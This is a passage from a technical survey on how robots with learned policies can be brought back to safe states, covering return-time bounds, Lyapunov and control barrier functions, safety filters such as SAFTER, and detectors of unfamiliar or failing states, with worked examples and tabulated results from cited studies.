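This is because the sum of $V$ and 0.6 times the number of steps taken has no tendency to rise or fall, so its average stays at 5. When the robot arrives, $V$ is zero, so 0.6 times the average number of steps is 5.

About a third of such robots get back in the minimum five steps, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, and about 1.7 per cent are still outside after 20. When robots work near people, these late returns may matter more than the average return time. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at very high speed, for which slowing to the speed limit *eventually* is not good enough. The paper proves a version of the same bound for robots with neural-network policies. If $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average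 from every state outside the target region, the expected return time is at most $V/\varepsilon$.

Their work also gives upper bounds on the chance of a long delay. For the corridor, the simplest formula gives a chance of no more than 8.3 per cent that the robot is still outside after 100 steps. A tighter formula, which uses the fact that the robot moves at most one cell at a time, lowers this bound to 0.3 per cent.

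On a worse floor, the average can turn against the robot. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 and moves the robot away with probability 0.6, in a corridor that goes on forever. Let $h$ be the chance that the robot ever gets one cell closer than it is now. Either it succeeds at once, or it slips back a cell and then has two cells to make up, so

$$h = 0.4 + 0.6\,h^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and $2/3$. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, settles which is right by analysing a gambler who plays against the odds with limited money and then letting the limit grow. The answer is $2/3$. The robot has five cells to make up, one after another, so its chance of ever returning is

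$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^5 = \frac{32}{243} \approx 13\%.$$

| Chance that a step succeeds | Chance of ever returning | Average steps to return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 8.3 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.4 | 13% | 25, among robots that do return |

The row for 0.5 is correct, though it looks like a mistake. With even odds, the robot is certain to return, but in a few runs it wanders so far first that the average return time is infinite. A proof that a robot returns "with probability 1" may therefore be of little use to someone waiting for it.

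A real corridor has an end, and the result depends heavily on what is there. With a wall at cell 20 and the bad odds of 0.4, the robot can't drift away forever, so it is certain to return, but it takes about 43,000 steps on average, or twelve hours at one step a second. If there is instead an open stairwell at cell 6, directly behind the robot, and the good odds of 0.8 are restored, Sigman's formula for a gambler who may go broke gives a 25 per cent chance that the robot falls down the stairs before it reaches safety. Its average progress in each cell is the same as before, but a slip on the first step is now enough to send it down the stairs.

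### Where the guarantee can fail

The five-step return assumes that the robot observes its true state and can predict what its actions will do, that nothing pushes it again on the way back, that the route does no harm, and that the policy keeps the robot there once it has returned.

Suppose the fall has damaged the position sensor, which now reads zero everywhere. The robot is at cell 5 but calculates that $V$ is zero, so it hands control to the trained policy and never runs the recovery rule, even though the rule is correct. Bad readings can disable the trained policy too. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a simulation in which a shift in the sensors left every trained policy unable to move until the experimenters switched on learning during operation. Some versions then recovered to nearly their original performance.

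A robot with perfect sensors may still be wrong about what its actions do. If a technician has reconnected the drive motor backwards, every step meant to bring the robot closer to safety moves it one cell further away, and $V$ goes 5, 6, 7 and keeps rising. A robot that can relearn how it moves doesn't have to know about the reversal beforehand, but it needs other assumptions. *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (2018) proves a form of return to the safe set after an abrupt change in a robot's dynamics. The proof uses a function of both the robot's state and its model of its own movement, so the model has to settle as well as the position. It also assumes, among other things, that the model has finitely many parameters and that the incoming data reflect how the robot really moves.

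Further pushes undo progress, and whether the robot still reaches the safe set depends on how often they come. Suppose that in the corridor where every step succeeds, a passing trolley knocks the robot back three cells after every third step. The robot walks from cell 5 to cell 2, lands at cell 5 again, and repeats this for as long as the trolleys keep coming. If they come after every fourth step, it walks from cell 5 to cell 1, gets knocked back to cell 4, and reaches the safe set four steps later. An engineer can include small, frequent disturbances in the probabilities for each step, as on the slippery floor, but large, irregular ones are new faults, and the count of steps starts again after each.

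The condition also places no limits on what happens on the way. If someone is sitting on the floor at cell 3, the robot drives into them on its second step and still meets the condition by returning in five steps. Goodall and Belardinelli rule this out by calling a state recoverable only if the robot reaches its target region within a fixed number of steps and every state along the way is in the safe set.

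They can require this because their robot is still safe when the backup controller takes over, and only has to reach a smaller region where the controller can hold it. A robot already outside the safe set has broken the safety requirement, so its recovery has to meet a weaker one, such as no contact with people. This weaker requirement would play the same role as the passage predicate in superstabilizing protocols. Even with the stricter definition, Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee requires a working backup controller and prior knowledge of the region in which it can hold the robot, the limits on disturbances and the amount of sensor noise.

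Once the robot is back in the safe set, the trained policy takes over again and may immediately lead it out. Suppose the robot steps from the safe set to cell 1 once in every ten steps on average, and the recovery rule then works with its usual probability of 0.8. Each trip outside lasts about 1.7 steps. The robot always returns, but it spends about a seventh of its time outside the safe set for as long as it operates.

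Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the system can't leave the target region once it has entered. They call the assumption reasonable because systems tend to move little around their stable points. A year later, all four researchers joined a new lead author to remove the assumption in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022). They point out that a pendulum balanced upright will not stay there by itself, since small disturbances keep tipping it. Assuming that it stays upright therefore means assuming that a good balancing policy already exists. Without the assumption, they note, the earlier conditions allow a system to leave and re-enter the region forever.

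Their remedy is to require that $V$ also fall on average in the outer part of the region, so that it can rise on average only in a core well away from the edge. A robot that strays from the core then tends to turn back before it leaves the region. The corridor example shows how much this can help. If the safe set is five cells long with a wall at the far end, and the policy moves toward the wall with the same probability of 0.8, a robot starting at the wall takes an average of 2,265 steps to leave the safe set. With ten cells, it takes an average of 2.3 million.

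Ansaripour and colleagues conclude that such a system eventually stays in the region for good, with probability 1. The corridor seems to be a counterexample. It meets their conditions, but as long as the floor stays slippery, the robot will sooner or later slip five times in a row, and then do so again. Their limit on the chance of leaving appears to apply to a single excursion from the core, but the robot makes a new one every few steps.

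## Which states a robot can return from

The robot in the corridor moved one cell at a time and stood still between steps. A real robot has momentum and motors of limited strength, so its chance of returning depends on both its position and its speed.

Suppose a wheeled robot has rolled two metres out of its safe set and is moving away at 1 metre per second. Its motors can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs at least one second and half a metre to stop. If there is an open stairwell 40 centimetres ahead, no command can prevent it from falling in, though a robot standing still at the same spot could drive back.

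### Dead ends, reachable states and regions of attraction

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts states into failures, dead ends and safe states. A *dead end* is a state that is not yet a failure but from which every policy leads to one. All remaining states are safe. The paper's example is a car approaching an obstacle. A car at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the obstacle is 24 metres away, the car still meets a requirement of "no collisions", but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at 4 metres per second. A safe set that contains every state where the requirement holds therefore includes some dead ends.

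Whether a state is a dead end depends on the best available actions, not on the policy the robot is running. Zhang and colleagues point out that a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads may conclude that narrow roads are deadly, though an expert could bring the car back. Their test assigns a penalty of 1 to a failure and multiplies it by a discount $\gamma$ for each step before the failure happens. If nothing is random and every dead end leads to a failure within $H$ steps, the best policy has a penalty of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ from a dead end and zero from a safe state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 50$, the penalty from a dead end is at least about 0.61, so a threshold can easily separate dead ends from safe states. Randomness, such as a slippery road, can close this gap because a failure may then happen by chance from almost any state.

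The *backward reachable set* of a target contains every state from which some series of commands brings the robot into the target within a given time. With no stairwell behind it, the rolling robot needs one second to stop and 2.2 seconds at full acceleration to cover the two and a half metres back to the edge of its safe set. The total is 3.2 seconds, so the robot is in the four-second backward reachable set but not the three-second one. If it must also be at rest when it arrives, it needs 4.2 seconds, because it has to brake for half the way back.

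Computing such sets exactly is practical only for small systems. A grid with ten values for each of the 48 numbers that the Go1's policy receives would have $10^{48}$ points. Engineers therefore use simplified models of the robot, or look for a single function that defines a smaller region from which they can prove the robot can return.

A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it converges to its target. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) uses a pendulum whose motor can produce at most 22.5% of the maximum torque that gravity exerts on it. If the pendulum is at rest more than 13 degrees from upright, the motor is too weak to push it straight up, so that state is outside the region of attraction of any controller that only pushes towards upright. The motor can still get the pendulum upright by swinging it back and forth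 until it has enough energy to reach the top.

An inverted pendulum that tips too far can swing down through the bottom and back up to upright. A humanoid leaning at the same angle can't recover that way because it would hit the floor. Whether a state counts as recoverable therefore depends on how much harm is acceptable during the recovery.

Learning can help a robot reach a region of attraction from further away. Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. A standard linear controller can do this reliably only near upright, where a linear approximation of the physics is accurate. A trained policy swings the pole into that region, and the system then switches to the linear controller. A separate mechanism tracks an energy budget and sets the policy's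 command to zero when the budget runs out. On a real cart, the pole converged despite errors in the model, and large disturbances did not make the system diverge. The linear controller's guarantee applies only inside its region, so the learned policy has to bring the pole there first.

### Actions that can only go downhill

A *Lyapunov function* $L$ assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that falls as the system moves. It is the continuous counterpart of the number of steps left in the corridor. Perkins and Barto compare it to energy that a system keeps losing. For example, a ball rolling on flat ground loses energy to friction, so it will certainly stop, even if nobody can predict where.

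They propose giving a learning program only actions that either enter the target or lower $L$ by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$. As in the corridor, this limits the number of steps to the target, here to $L(s)/\Delta$, rounded up. Unlike the robot in the corridor, the program doesn't have to pick out the good actions, because every available action is good. The limit therefore holds whether the program is learning, choosing at random or running a frozen policy far outside its training distribution, which makes the proposal attractive for deployed robots. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the proposal as the earliest work to combine Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning.

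For the pendulum, Perkins and Barto used mechanical energy,

$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\theta^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $\dot\theta$ the speed of rotation. $E$ is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it balances upright. The motor adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction of the swing. Once $E$ reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum will coast up towards the balanced position. The Lyapunov function is therefore $L = 2 - E$. In the first experiment the program chose once a second between two control laws, one with full torque and one with half, that both always add energy. Later experiments loosened the restriction. Each test stopped after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached upright.

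| What the program could choose | First ten tests that succeeded | Longest test | Average time at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only laws that add energy | 100% | 35.2 s | 21.0 s |
| Those laws and constant torques | 96% | 900 s | 19.8 s |
| Only constant torques | 82% | 900 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torques and a balancing law, with no use of energy | 50% | 900 s | 18.7 s |

The second row shows that having good actions available isn't enough. The program could still repeat a constant torque that kept the pendulum in a cycle forever, and in some tests the pendulum entered such a cycle.

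The last column shows how the restriction worsens performance. Near each turning point the pendulum hardly moves, so the motor can add little energy there. A better strategy briefly pushes against the swing to turn the pendulum round sooner, but this lowers $E$ and breaks the rule. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that finding a suitable $L$ can also be hard.

A weaker theorem covers cases where descent is not guaranteed at each step. If $L$ has an upper limit $U$, and each step lowers it by $\Delta$ with at least some fixed positive probability, the system reaches the target with probability 1. The upper limit plays the same role as the wall at the end of the corridor, and the guarantee is just as weak. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of descending and five descents in a row are needed, the proof guarantees only a 1-in-100,000 chance of success in every five steps. In a second task, random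 knocks to the pendulum's angle will bring it near upright again and again with probability 1, even if the motor does nothing.

### A barrier that also pulls

Many safety requirements set a limit instead of a target. Suppose a robot has to stay at least one metre from a wall, and let $h$ be its distance from the wall minus one metre. Then $h$ is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. A function like this is a *control barrier function* if some available command always satisfies

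$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions in place of $\alpha h$, and some authors, including Kushwaha and Biron, reverse the sign of $h$.) A filter between the policy and the motors replaces each command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

Inside the safe set, the robot may approach the limit, but the inequality lowers its maximum approach speed as it gets closer. Two metres from the wall, $h = 1$, and with $\alpha = 1$ per second the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 1.1 metres the maximum is 0.1 metres per second, and at one metre it is zero. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, so the set satisfies closure.

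Outside the safe set, $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha h$ is positive and the same inequality forces $h$ to rise. Solving it gives

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

If something shoves the robot to half a metre from the wall, $h = -0.5$. After three seconds $h$ is at least $-0.5 \times e^{-3} \approx -0.025$, so the robot is at most 2.5 centimetres too close. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, stress this second effect, which makes the safe set *asymptotically stable*, meaning nearby states outside it converge to it over time. This holds only where the inequality can be satisfied.

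This guarantee is weaker than convergence in finitely many steps, because the bound on $h$ never reaches zero. The robot may do better than the bound, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will. Under a steady disturbance, the bound may not even approach zero. If a draught pushes the robot towards the wall at 10 centimetres per second more than the filter allows for, the bound settles at $h = -0.1$. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves the general result that the system converges to an enlarged set, which grows with the disturbance.

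The simplest remedy is to make the filter aim further inside the safe region. If it applies the same rule to $h - 0.1$, as though the limit were 1.1 metres, the robot that starts at half a metre passes the real limit within $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ seconds. However, the rule now also pushes the robot out of the safe strip between 1 and 1.1 metres.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. The method computes a set that the robot can stay in despite a hypothetical disturbance, then certifies only a shrunken copy of that set as safe. The filter can guarantee a return from the space between the two sets. Allowing for a larger disturbance widens that space but shrinks the certified set, so the filter interferes more in normal operation.

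Another remedy is to change the form of the rule to $\dot h \ge \sqrt{|h|}$ outside the safe set. In matching units, this brings the robot back from $h = -0.5$ within about 1.4 seconds. Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, note that rules of this family can make the controls chatter near the boundary and may demand more than the motors can deliver. They instead make $h$ exactly follow a curve that rises from its present value to zero at a chosen time. An optimizer picks the curve's shape to suit the control limits.

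The method was tested on simulated automated cars at a roundabout, where a car entering a new section may already be too close to another car for the next merge. The method restored the required gap before the merge and was feasible more often than the usual finite-time rule. It still can't restore the gap if that would take more braking or acceleration than the car can produce.

### When the motors are too weak

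For most robots the rate of change of $h$ has two parts,

$$\dot h = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u.$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ would change with no command, and the second is the effect of the command $u$. ($L_f$ and $L_g$ are standard notation for these rates and are unrelated to the Lyapunov function $L$.) The inequality cannot be satisfied in any state where even the best permitted $u$ leaves $\dot h$ below $-\alpha h$. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives the condition for motors of unlimited strength. That condition can fail only where the command has no immediate effect on $h$, but with real motors, whose strength is limited, it can fail in many more states.

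Lowering $\alpha$ sometimes gives the robot a requirement it can meet. At half a metre from the wall, $\alpha = 1$ requires it to back away at 0.5 metres per second, which it can't do if its top reverse speed is 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the required speed drops to 0.3. After three seconds the robot is then at most 8 centimetres too close, whereas with $\alpha = 1$ the limit would be 2.5 centimetres.

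For the braking car, no choice of $\alpha$ helps. Distance alone is a poor $h$ here, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. A better choice is the distance left over after a full stop,

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle. Under full braking $d$ and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $\dot h = 0$, and any weaker braking makes $\dot h$ negative. Zero is good enough while $h$ is zero or more. But at 24 metres and 20 metres per second $h = -1$, and the inequality demands that $h$ rise, which the brakes can't achieve. Every state with negative $h$ is a dead end. The barrier function gives this car complete closure and no convergence at all.

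### Checking that the robot can still stop

Unlike the car, a robot that turns among dozens of obstacles has no simple formula for its stopping distance, so its filter can simulate the stop. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, October 2026) applied this idea to a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. One frozen policy moves the legs, and a second policy chooses the walking speed and direction ten times a second. The filter acts on the second policy's commands.

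At each update, a laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles in 120 directions. The filter predicts the path the robot would take if its walking command began fading to zero immediately. It then checks the robot's clearance from every scanned point at 20 moments over the next four seconds. At the end of the predicted stop, the robot must also be outside a margin 60 centimetres wider than usual and moving slowly enough to stay outside it.

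The filter combines all the results $c$ into one number,

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_{c} e^{-\kappa c},$$

which is never larger than the smallest $c$. If it is positive, so is every individual clearance. It then serves as $h$ in a barrier inequality, and a short formula gives the smallest change to the command that satisfies it. The whole calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 when a solver handles the conditions separately. The filter also runs during training, so the policy learns how its commands will be altered.

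Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five simulated maps and tested it on three new ones. The low-shift map had more obstacles in the familiar rows, with the start and goal swapped. The medium-shift map had narrower gaps between the rows. The high-shift map had obstacles of new sizes, a square obstacle, and even narrower gaps. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
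|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Barrier filter on present clearance only | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| Same backup check as SAFTER, solved by an optimizer | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |

Checking whether the robot can still stop clearly helps. Cinun and Hu write that SAFTER outperformed the baselines, but the closely matched method in the third row did better than SAFTER at low and high shift, so the benefit probably comes more from the backup check than from how SAFTER solves it. On two real courses, SAFTER succeeded in 22 and 23 of 30 attempts, while the filter on present clearance succeeded in 17 and 5. Cinun and Hu did not try the matched method on the real robot.

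At high shift, 38.6 per cent of SAFTER's attempts still ended in a collision or a fall. Its safety theorem covers a simplified robot in continuous time. It does not cover the time between updates, hidden or moving obstacles, or the difference between the commanded speed and the body's actual motion. That difference may be large. In the filter's model, a commanded speed of 2 metres per second fades so fast that the robot stops within 25 centimetres, with an initial deceleration of 16 metres per second squared. The robot's feet probably can't grip an ordinary floor well enough to slow it that quickly.

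Another of their experiments suggests how much these gaps matter. They trained a second policy with a cruder approximation of the filter's effect in the learning step, but left the filter itself unchanged. Success at high shift fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent, and every failed attempt ended in a collision or a fall. If the filter had kept the real motion safe, a bad policy would have left the robots stuck instead of making them crash.

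SAFTER is also designed to keep a robot in recoverable states, not to return it to them. The theorem assumes that the robot can stop safely at the start. The model describes a robot moving upright on a flat floor, so it does not cover a robot lying on its back.

### Stabilizing a distribution

Random disturbances may make it impossible to keep a robot in any fixed set of states, but the probability distribution over its states can still stabilize. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is about controlling that distribution. The motivation is that a robot's average speed doesn't determine how often it breaks a speed limit.

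In their framework, the policy receives the current distribution of states, $\rho_k$, and is penalized for the *dissimilarity* between $\rho_k$ and a target distribution $\rho_\star$, which is zero when the two are the same. Although each robot moves at random, the distribution changes predictably once the action is fixed. Ordinary Lyapunov methods therefore apply to the distribution, provided a short list of numbers $\omega$, such as averages and spreads, describes it well enough. The target is stable if a distribution that starts close to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the dissimilarity also tends to zero.

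For a learned policy the condition becomes

$$W(\omega_{k+1}) - W(\omega_k) \le -\sigma(\lVert\omega_k - \omega_\star\rVert) + \bar\Delta.$$

$W$ is a Lyapunov function, $\sigma$ is a rate of descent that grows with the distance from the target, and $\bar\Delta$ is a limit on all the errors from learning and estimation. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of the distance and $\bar\Delta$ is 0.02, the theorem guarantees descent only when the distance is greater than 0.2.

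Shen and colleagues tested the approach on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The robot had to keep its speed within a band just below a limit and its body level. Since a single robot can't observe its own distribution, the policy received estimates of it, the averages and spreads of recent sensor readings. With an added constraint on speeding, the best version met the target in 99 per cent of the later steps, and in 87 per cent with moderate sensor noise. A standard method with the same constraint met the target in 23 per cent without the noise and 21 per cent with it. Without the constraint, the new method met the target reliably in only two of five training runs. Some runs of the standard methods ended with the robot flipped over, but none did when the policy received the distribution estimates.

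These results are experimental. Shen and colleagues checked their guarantees on a linear system with one variable and did not compute them for HalfCheetah. A guarantee about the distribution would also be weaker than a guarantee of recovery. If 5 per cent of a fleet of robots are on their backs at any time, the distribution is stable whether those robots get up and others fall, or the same ones never get up.

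### Certificates learned from data

The pendulum's energy and the Go2's clearances come from known physics and geometry. For more complicated robots, researchers often train a neural network to supply $L$ or $h$. But such a certificate may be as untested in unfamiliar states as the policy is, so a robot that follows it may not return to safety. The car in Seo and colleagues' work, whose learned model predicted a jump out of a forbidden zone, is an example of this failure.

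One approach is to keep the robot within its training distribution, as Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) propose in *Lyapunov Density Models*. They count a state-action pair as familiar if its density in the training data, $P(s,a)$, is at least a threshold $c$. Checking the density one step at a time isn't enough, because a familiar action may lead to a state where every further action is unfamiliar. In *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, Kang (2022) compares this to a drone that flies straight because the next metre is clear, then can't turn in time to miss a tree.

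A *Lyapunov density model* looks at the whole path ahead:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \ldots}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; -\log P(s_t,a_t).$$

$G$ is the negative log of the lowest density the robot meets if it takes an action and then follows the path that keeps this minimum as high as possible. Suppose one action has a density of 0.5 now but leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.01, while another has a density of 0.2 now and can stay at 0.2. With a threshold of $c = 0.1$, a check on current density alone allows both. The first action has $G = -\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ and the second has $G = -\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$. The limit on $G$ is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$, so only the second passes. If $G is exact, a robot that starts under the limit can stay under it forever. This is closure for the training distribution, though states that are common in the training data may still be unsafe.

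In practice a network has to learn $G$ from the same data, so the objection applies to $G$ as well. Kang acknowledges this and answers that a weaker guarantee still holds, depending on the size of the learning errors. In simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood-sugar control, the learned $G$ worked better than a density check alone. The hopper fell over when the threshold was too low and stood still when it was too high, so the threshold had to be chosen carefully. Kang's answer is reasonable for a robot that is still in familiar states, but it helps little once a shove has put the robot on its back, because the errors there may be large and nobody has measured them.

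*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) instead allows the certificate to be wrong. The program includes a *stabilizer*, a conventional controller that already brings the system to its goal. At each step, the program tries to adjust the certificate, a learned function, so that its value at the current state is lower than at the last success by at least a fixed amount. If this succeeds, the learned policy chooses the next action; otherwise the stabilizer does. Because the value must stay positive, the number of successes is limited. For example, if the value starts at 10 and must drop by at least 0.1 each time, there can be at most 99 successes. After the last success, the stabilizer stays in control permanently, so even a badly wrong certificate can only delay the return.

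The proof requires a stabilizer that works from every state, so it assumes that every state is recoverable. On a real robot, the learned policy could reach an unrecoverable state during those 99 steps. For a robot on its back, the stabilizer would have to be a controller that can already get the robot up.

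## How a robot can tell that it has left familiar states

A controller that can get a robot off its back is useful only if something starts it. Dijkstra's ring needs no trigger because the rules it follows in normal operation also correct its errors. But a walking policy keeps sending walking commands whatever state the robot is in, so most recovery schemes add a *detector*, a program that computes a score from sensor readings and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

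A robot can detect that it is on its back with one line of code, because the measured direction of gravity has reversed. A cracked shin, an unexpected load or a patch of ice is harder to detect, because each sensor reading may stay within its normal range while only the combination or sequence of readings is abnormal.

### Five signals and their blind spots

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the networks' outputs match the data and therefore one another. Elsewhere the outputs usually spread out, and the spread serves as the score. Seo and colleagues use this score in their safety filter.

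*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a case that this filter misses. Cao and Bansal trained a model of a simulated car on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed, because all its networks had learned the same dry-road physics and made the same wrong prediction.

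*Dropout* produces a similar spread from a single network. The program runs the network several times, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off, and measures how much the output varies. Because the runs share one set of weights, they can easily share an error. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAPT* that ensembles and dropout can both miss a changed environment while the policy remains confidently wrong. Repeated runs also take time. The humanoid in their study acts 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per action. Their detector needs only one run, which takes 1.6 milliseconds, but ten such runs in sequence would take 16 milliseconds.

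A *density model* estimates how common a reading was in the training data and raises an alarm when the estimate is low. Input complexity is known to bias these estimates, and a very plain input can score as more typical than the training data. A camera pressed against a blank wall might therefore pass as normal.

*Random network distillation* measures novelty without estimating a density. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use two networks. One, $g$, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce those outputs on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation $o$ is the gap between them:

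$$s(o) = \lVert f_\theta(o) - g(o) \rVert.$$

The gap is usually large for an unfamiliar observation because $f_\theta$ hasn't been trained on similar ones. But if ice looks like ordinary floor, the gap stays small.

*Prediction error* can reveal the ice, because it compares a model's forecast $\hat z_t$ with the state $z_t$ that the sensors then indicate:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert.$$

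When Cao and Bansal's simulated car drove onto a slippery patch, it travelled further in each step than the model forecast, and the error rose sharply. Their filter sets a radius around each forecast, searches within it for the most dangerous state, and switches to a safety policy if that state is too dangerous. The car turned away in time. Lowering a parameter $\alpha$ enlarges the radius. In their robot-arm experiments, $\alpha$ falls by 0.04 whenever an error exceeds the radius and rises by 0.01 whenever one doesn't, so in the long run about one error in five exceeds it, though a separate cap on the radius can raise that share.

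However, the error appears only once the car is on the patch. Some harmless events also produce large errors. When a robot arm picked up a dustpan holding a tomato, the error spiked because the tomato bounced unpredictably. A model may also accurately predict movement that leads to harm, so a robot walking steadily towards a stairwell produces no unusual error until its first foot drops.

A *learned risk estimate* comes from examples of what went wrong. In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) train a network to estimate both the risk of a collision and a cost that rises as the robot approaches an obstacle. Such estimates repeat the errors of whatever produced their training examples. Cao and Bansal also tested a filter that becomes more cautious when successive risk estimates disagree. The car using this filter also crashed.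 On the slippery patch, its estimates were consistent for several steps but wrong, because they all came from the same dry-road model.

### Strange scenes and failing robots

Much of the recent work on detection concerns *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. These are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements, usually for a robot arm. Most learn mainly by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but the same question about unfamiliar states applies to a frozen VLA.

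*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that one small VLA succeeded 79 per cent of the time on unaltered tasks. The rate was 64 per cent with the objects rearranged, 60 per cent with different lighting, 34 per cent with the camera changed and 6 per cent with the instructions altered.

A perfect detector of unfamiliar states would flag every run under the new lighting, though 60 per cent of them would have succeeded, and none of the unaltered runs, though 21 per cent of those failed. *EqC* (2026) therefore argues that intervention should depend on whether the policy is failing rather than on whether the scene is unfamiliar. Slips, blocked views and accumulating control errors still occur in familiar set-ups.

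These experiments count a run as a failure if the robot doesn't finish its task, whether or not anything dangerous happened. Leaving a block on the table is therefore a failure, but bruising a bystander while finishing the task isn't. A detector trained on such labels may not help an engineer much in identifying the safe set.

Because unfamiliar states don't always lead to failure, Römer and colleagues require two warnings at once before predicting one. The first is a high novelty score over several recent observations. The second is high *entropy* in the policy's actions, which the program estimates by sampling many possible action sequences for the same moment and measuring how widely they scatter. Variance would be misleading because passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are very different actions that may both be good. Across five tasks, requiring both warnings caught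 91 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 35 per cent of successful runs. Accepting either warning caught essentially every failure but also flagged 95 per cent of successful runs.

### Detectors on trial

Munn and colleagues tested their detector, RAPT, on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose policies were trained with reinforcement learning. RAPT learns from simulation what normal readings look like and how much each one varies. It raises an alarm if any single reading, or the average over all readings, is far less probable than it ever was during calibration. Checking each reading separately matters because a fault in one wrist barely changes an average over the whole body.

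In simulation, Munn and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.5 per cent of normal episodes caused a false alarm. At that threshold, RAPT detected between 67 and 75 per cent of the injected faults, depending on the task, while the best alternative overall detected between 30 and 44 per cent. They also tested the real robot in 15 normal trials and 63 trials with a disturbance or fault, including pushes, added loads, delays and motor failures. RAPT detected 54 of the 63, or 56 with the help of fixed limits on the readings.

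It raised one false alarm in 15 normal trials, during a ten-minute run. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate per trial could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 30 per cent. The calibration used three one-minute runs on the real robot, so a joint that was already damaged during those runs would probably count as normal afterwards. These rates count an alarm at any point in a trial, so they don't show how much warning the robot had.

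*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured warning time on 600 simulated runs of the VLA π0.5, half of which failed. Its detector estimates the remaining work from the VLA's internal signals and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. The paper compared this detector with two versions of *SAFE* (2025), a small network that learns a failure score from the internal signals of successful and failed runs. The table gives the percentage of failures each detector had caught by successive points in the run, with false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs.

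| Detector | A quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 | 19 | 54 | 64 |
| SAFE, without memory | 0 | 8 | 41 | 77 |
| SAFE, with memory | 11 | 37 | 59 | 72 |

Most alarms came in the second half, and the end-of-episode figures may overstate the detectors' performance. This is because, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *EgoOddball*, many tests stop a successful run as soon as the robot finishes but let a failed run continue to a time limit. If a success ends at step 16 and a failure at step 48, a clock that raises an alarm at step 24 classifies both correctly without any sensor.

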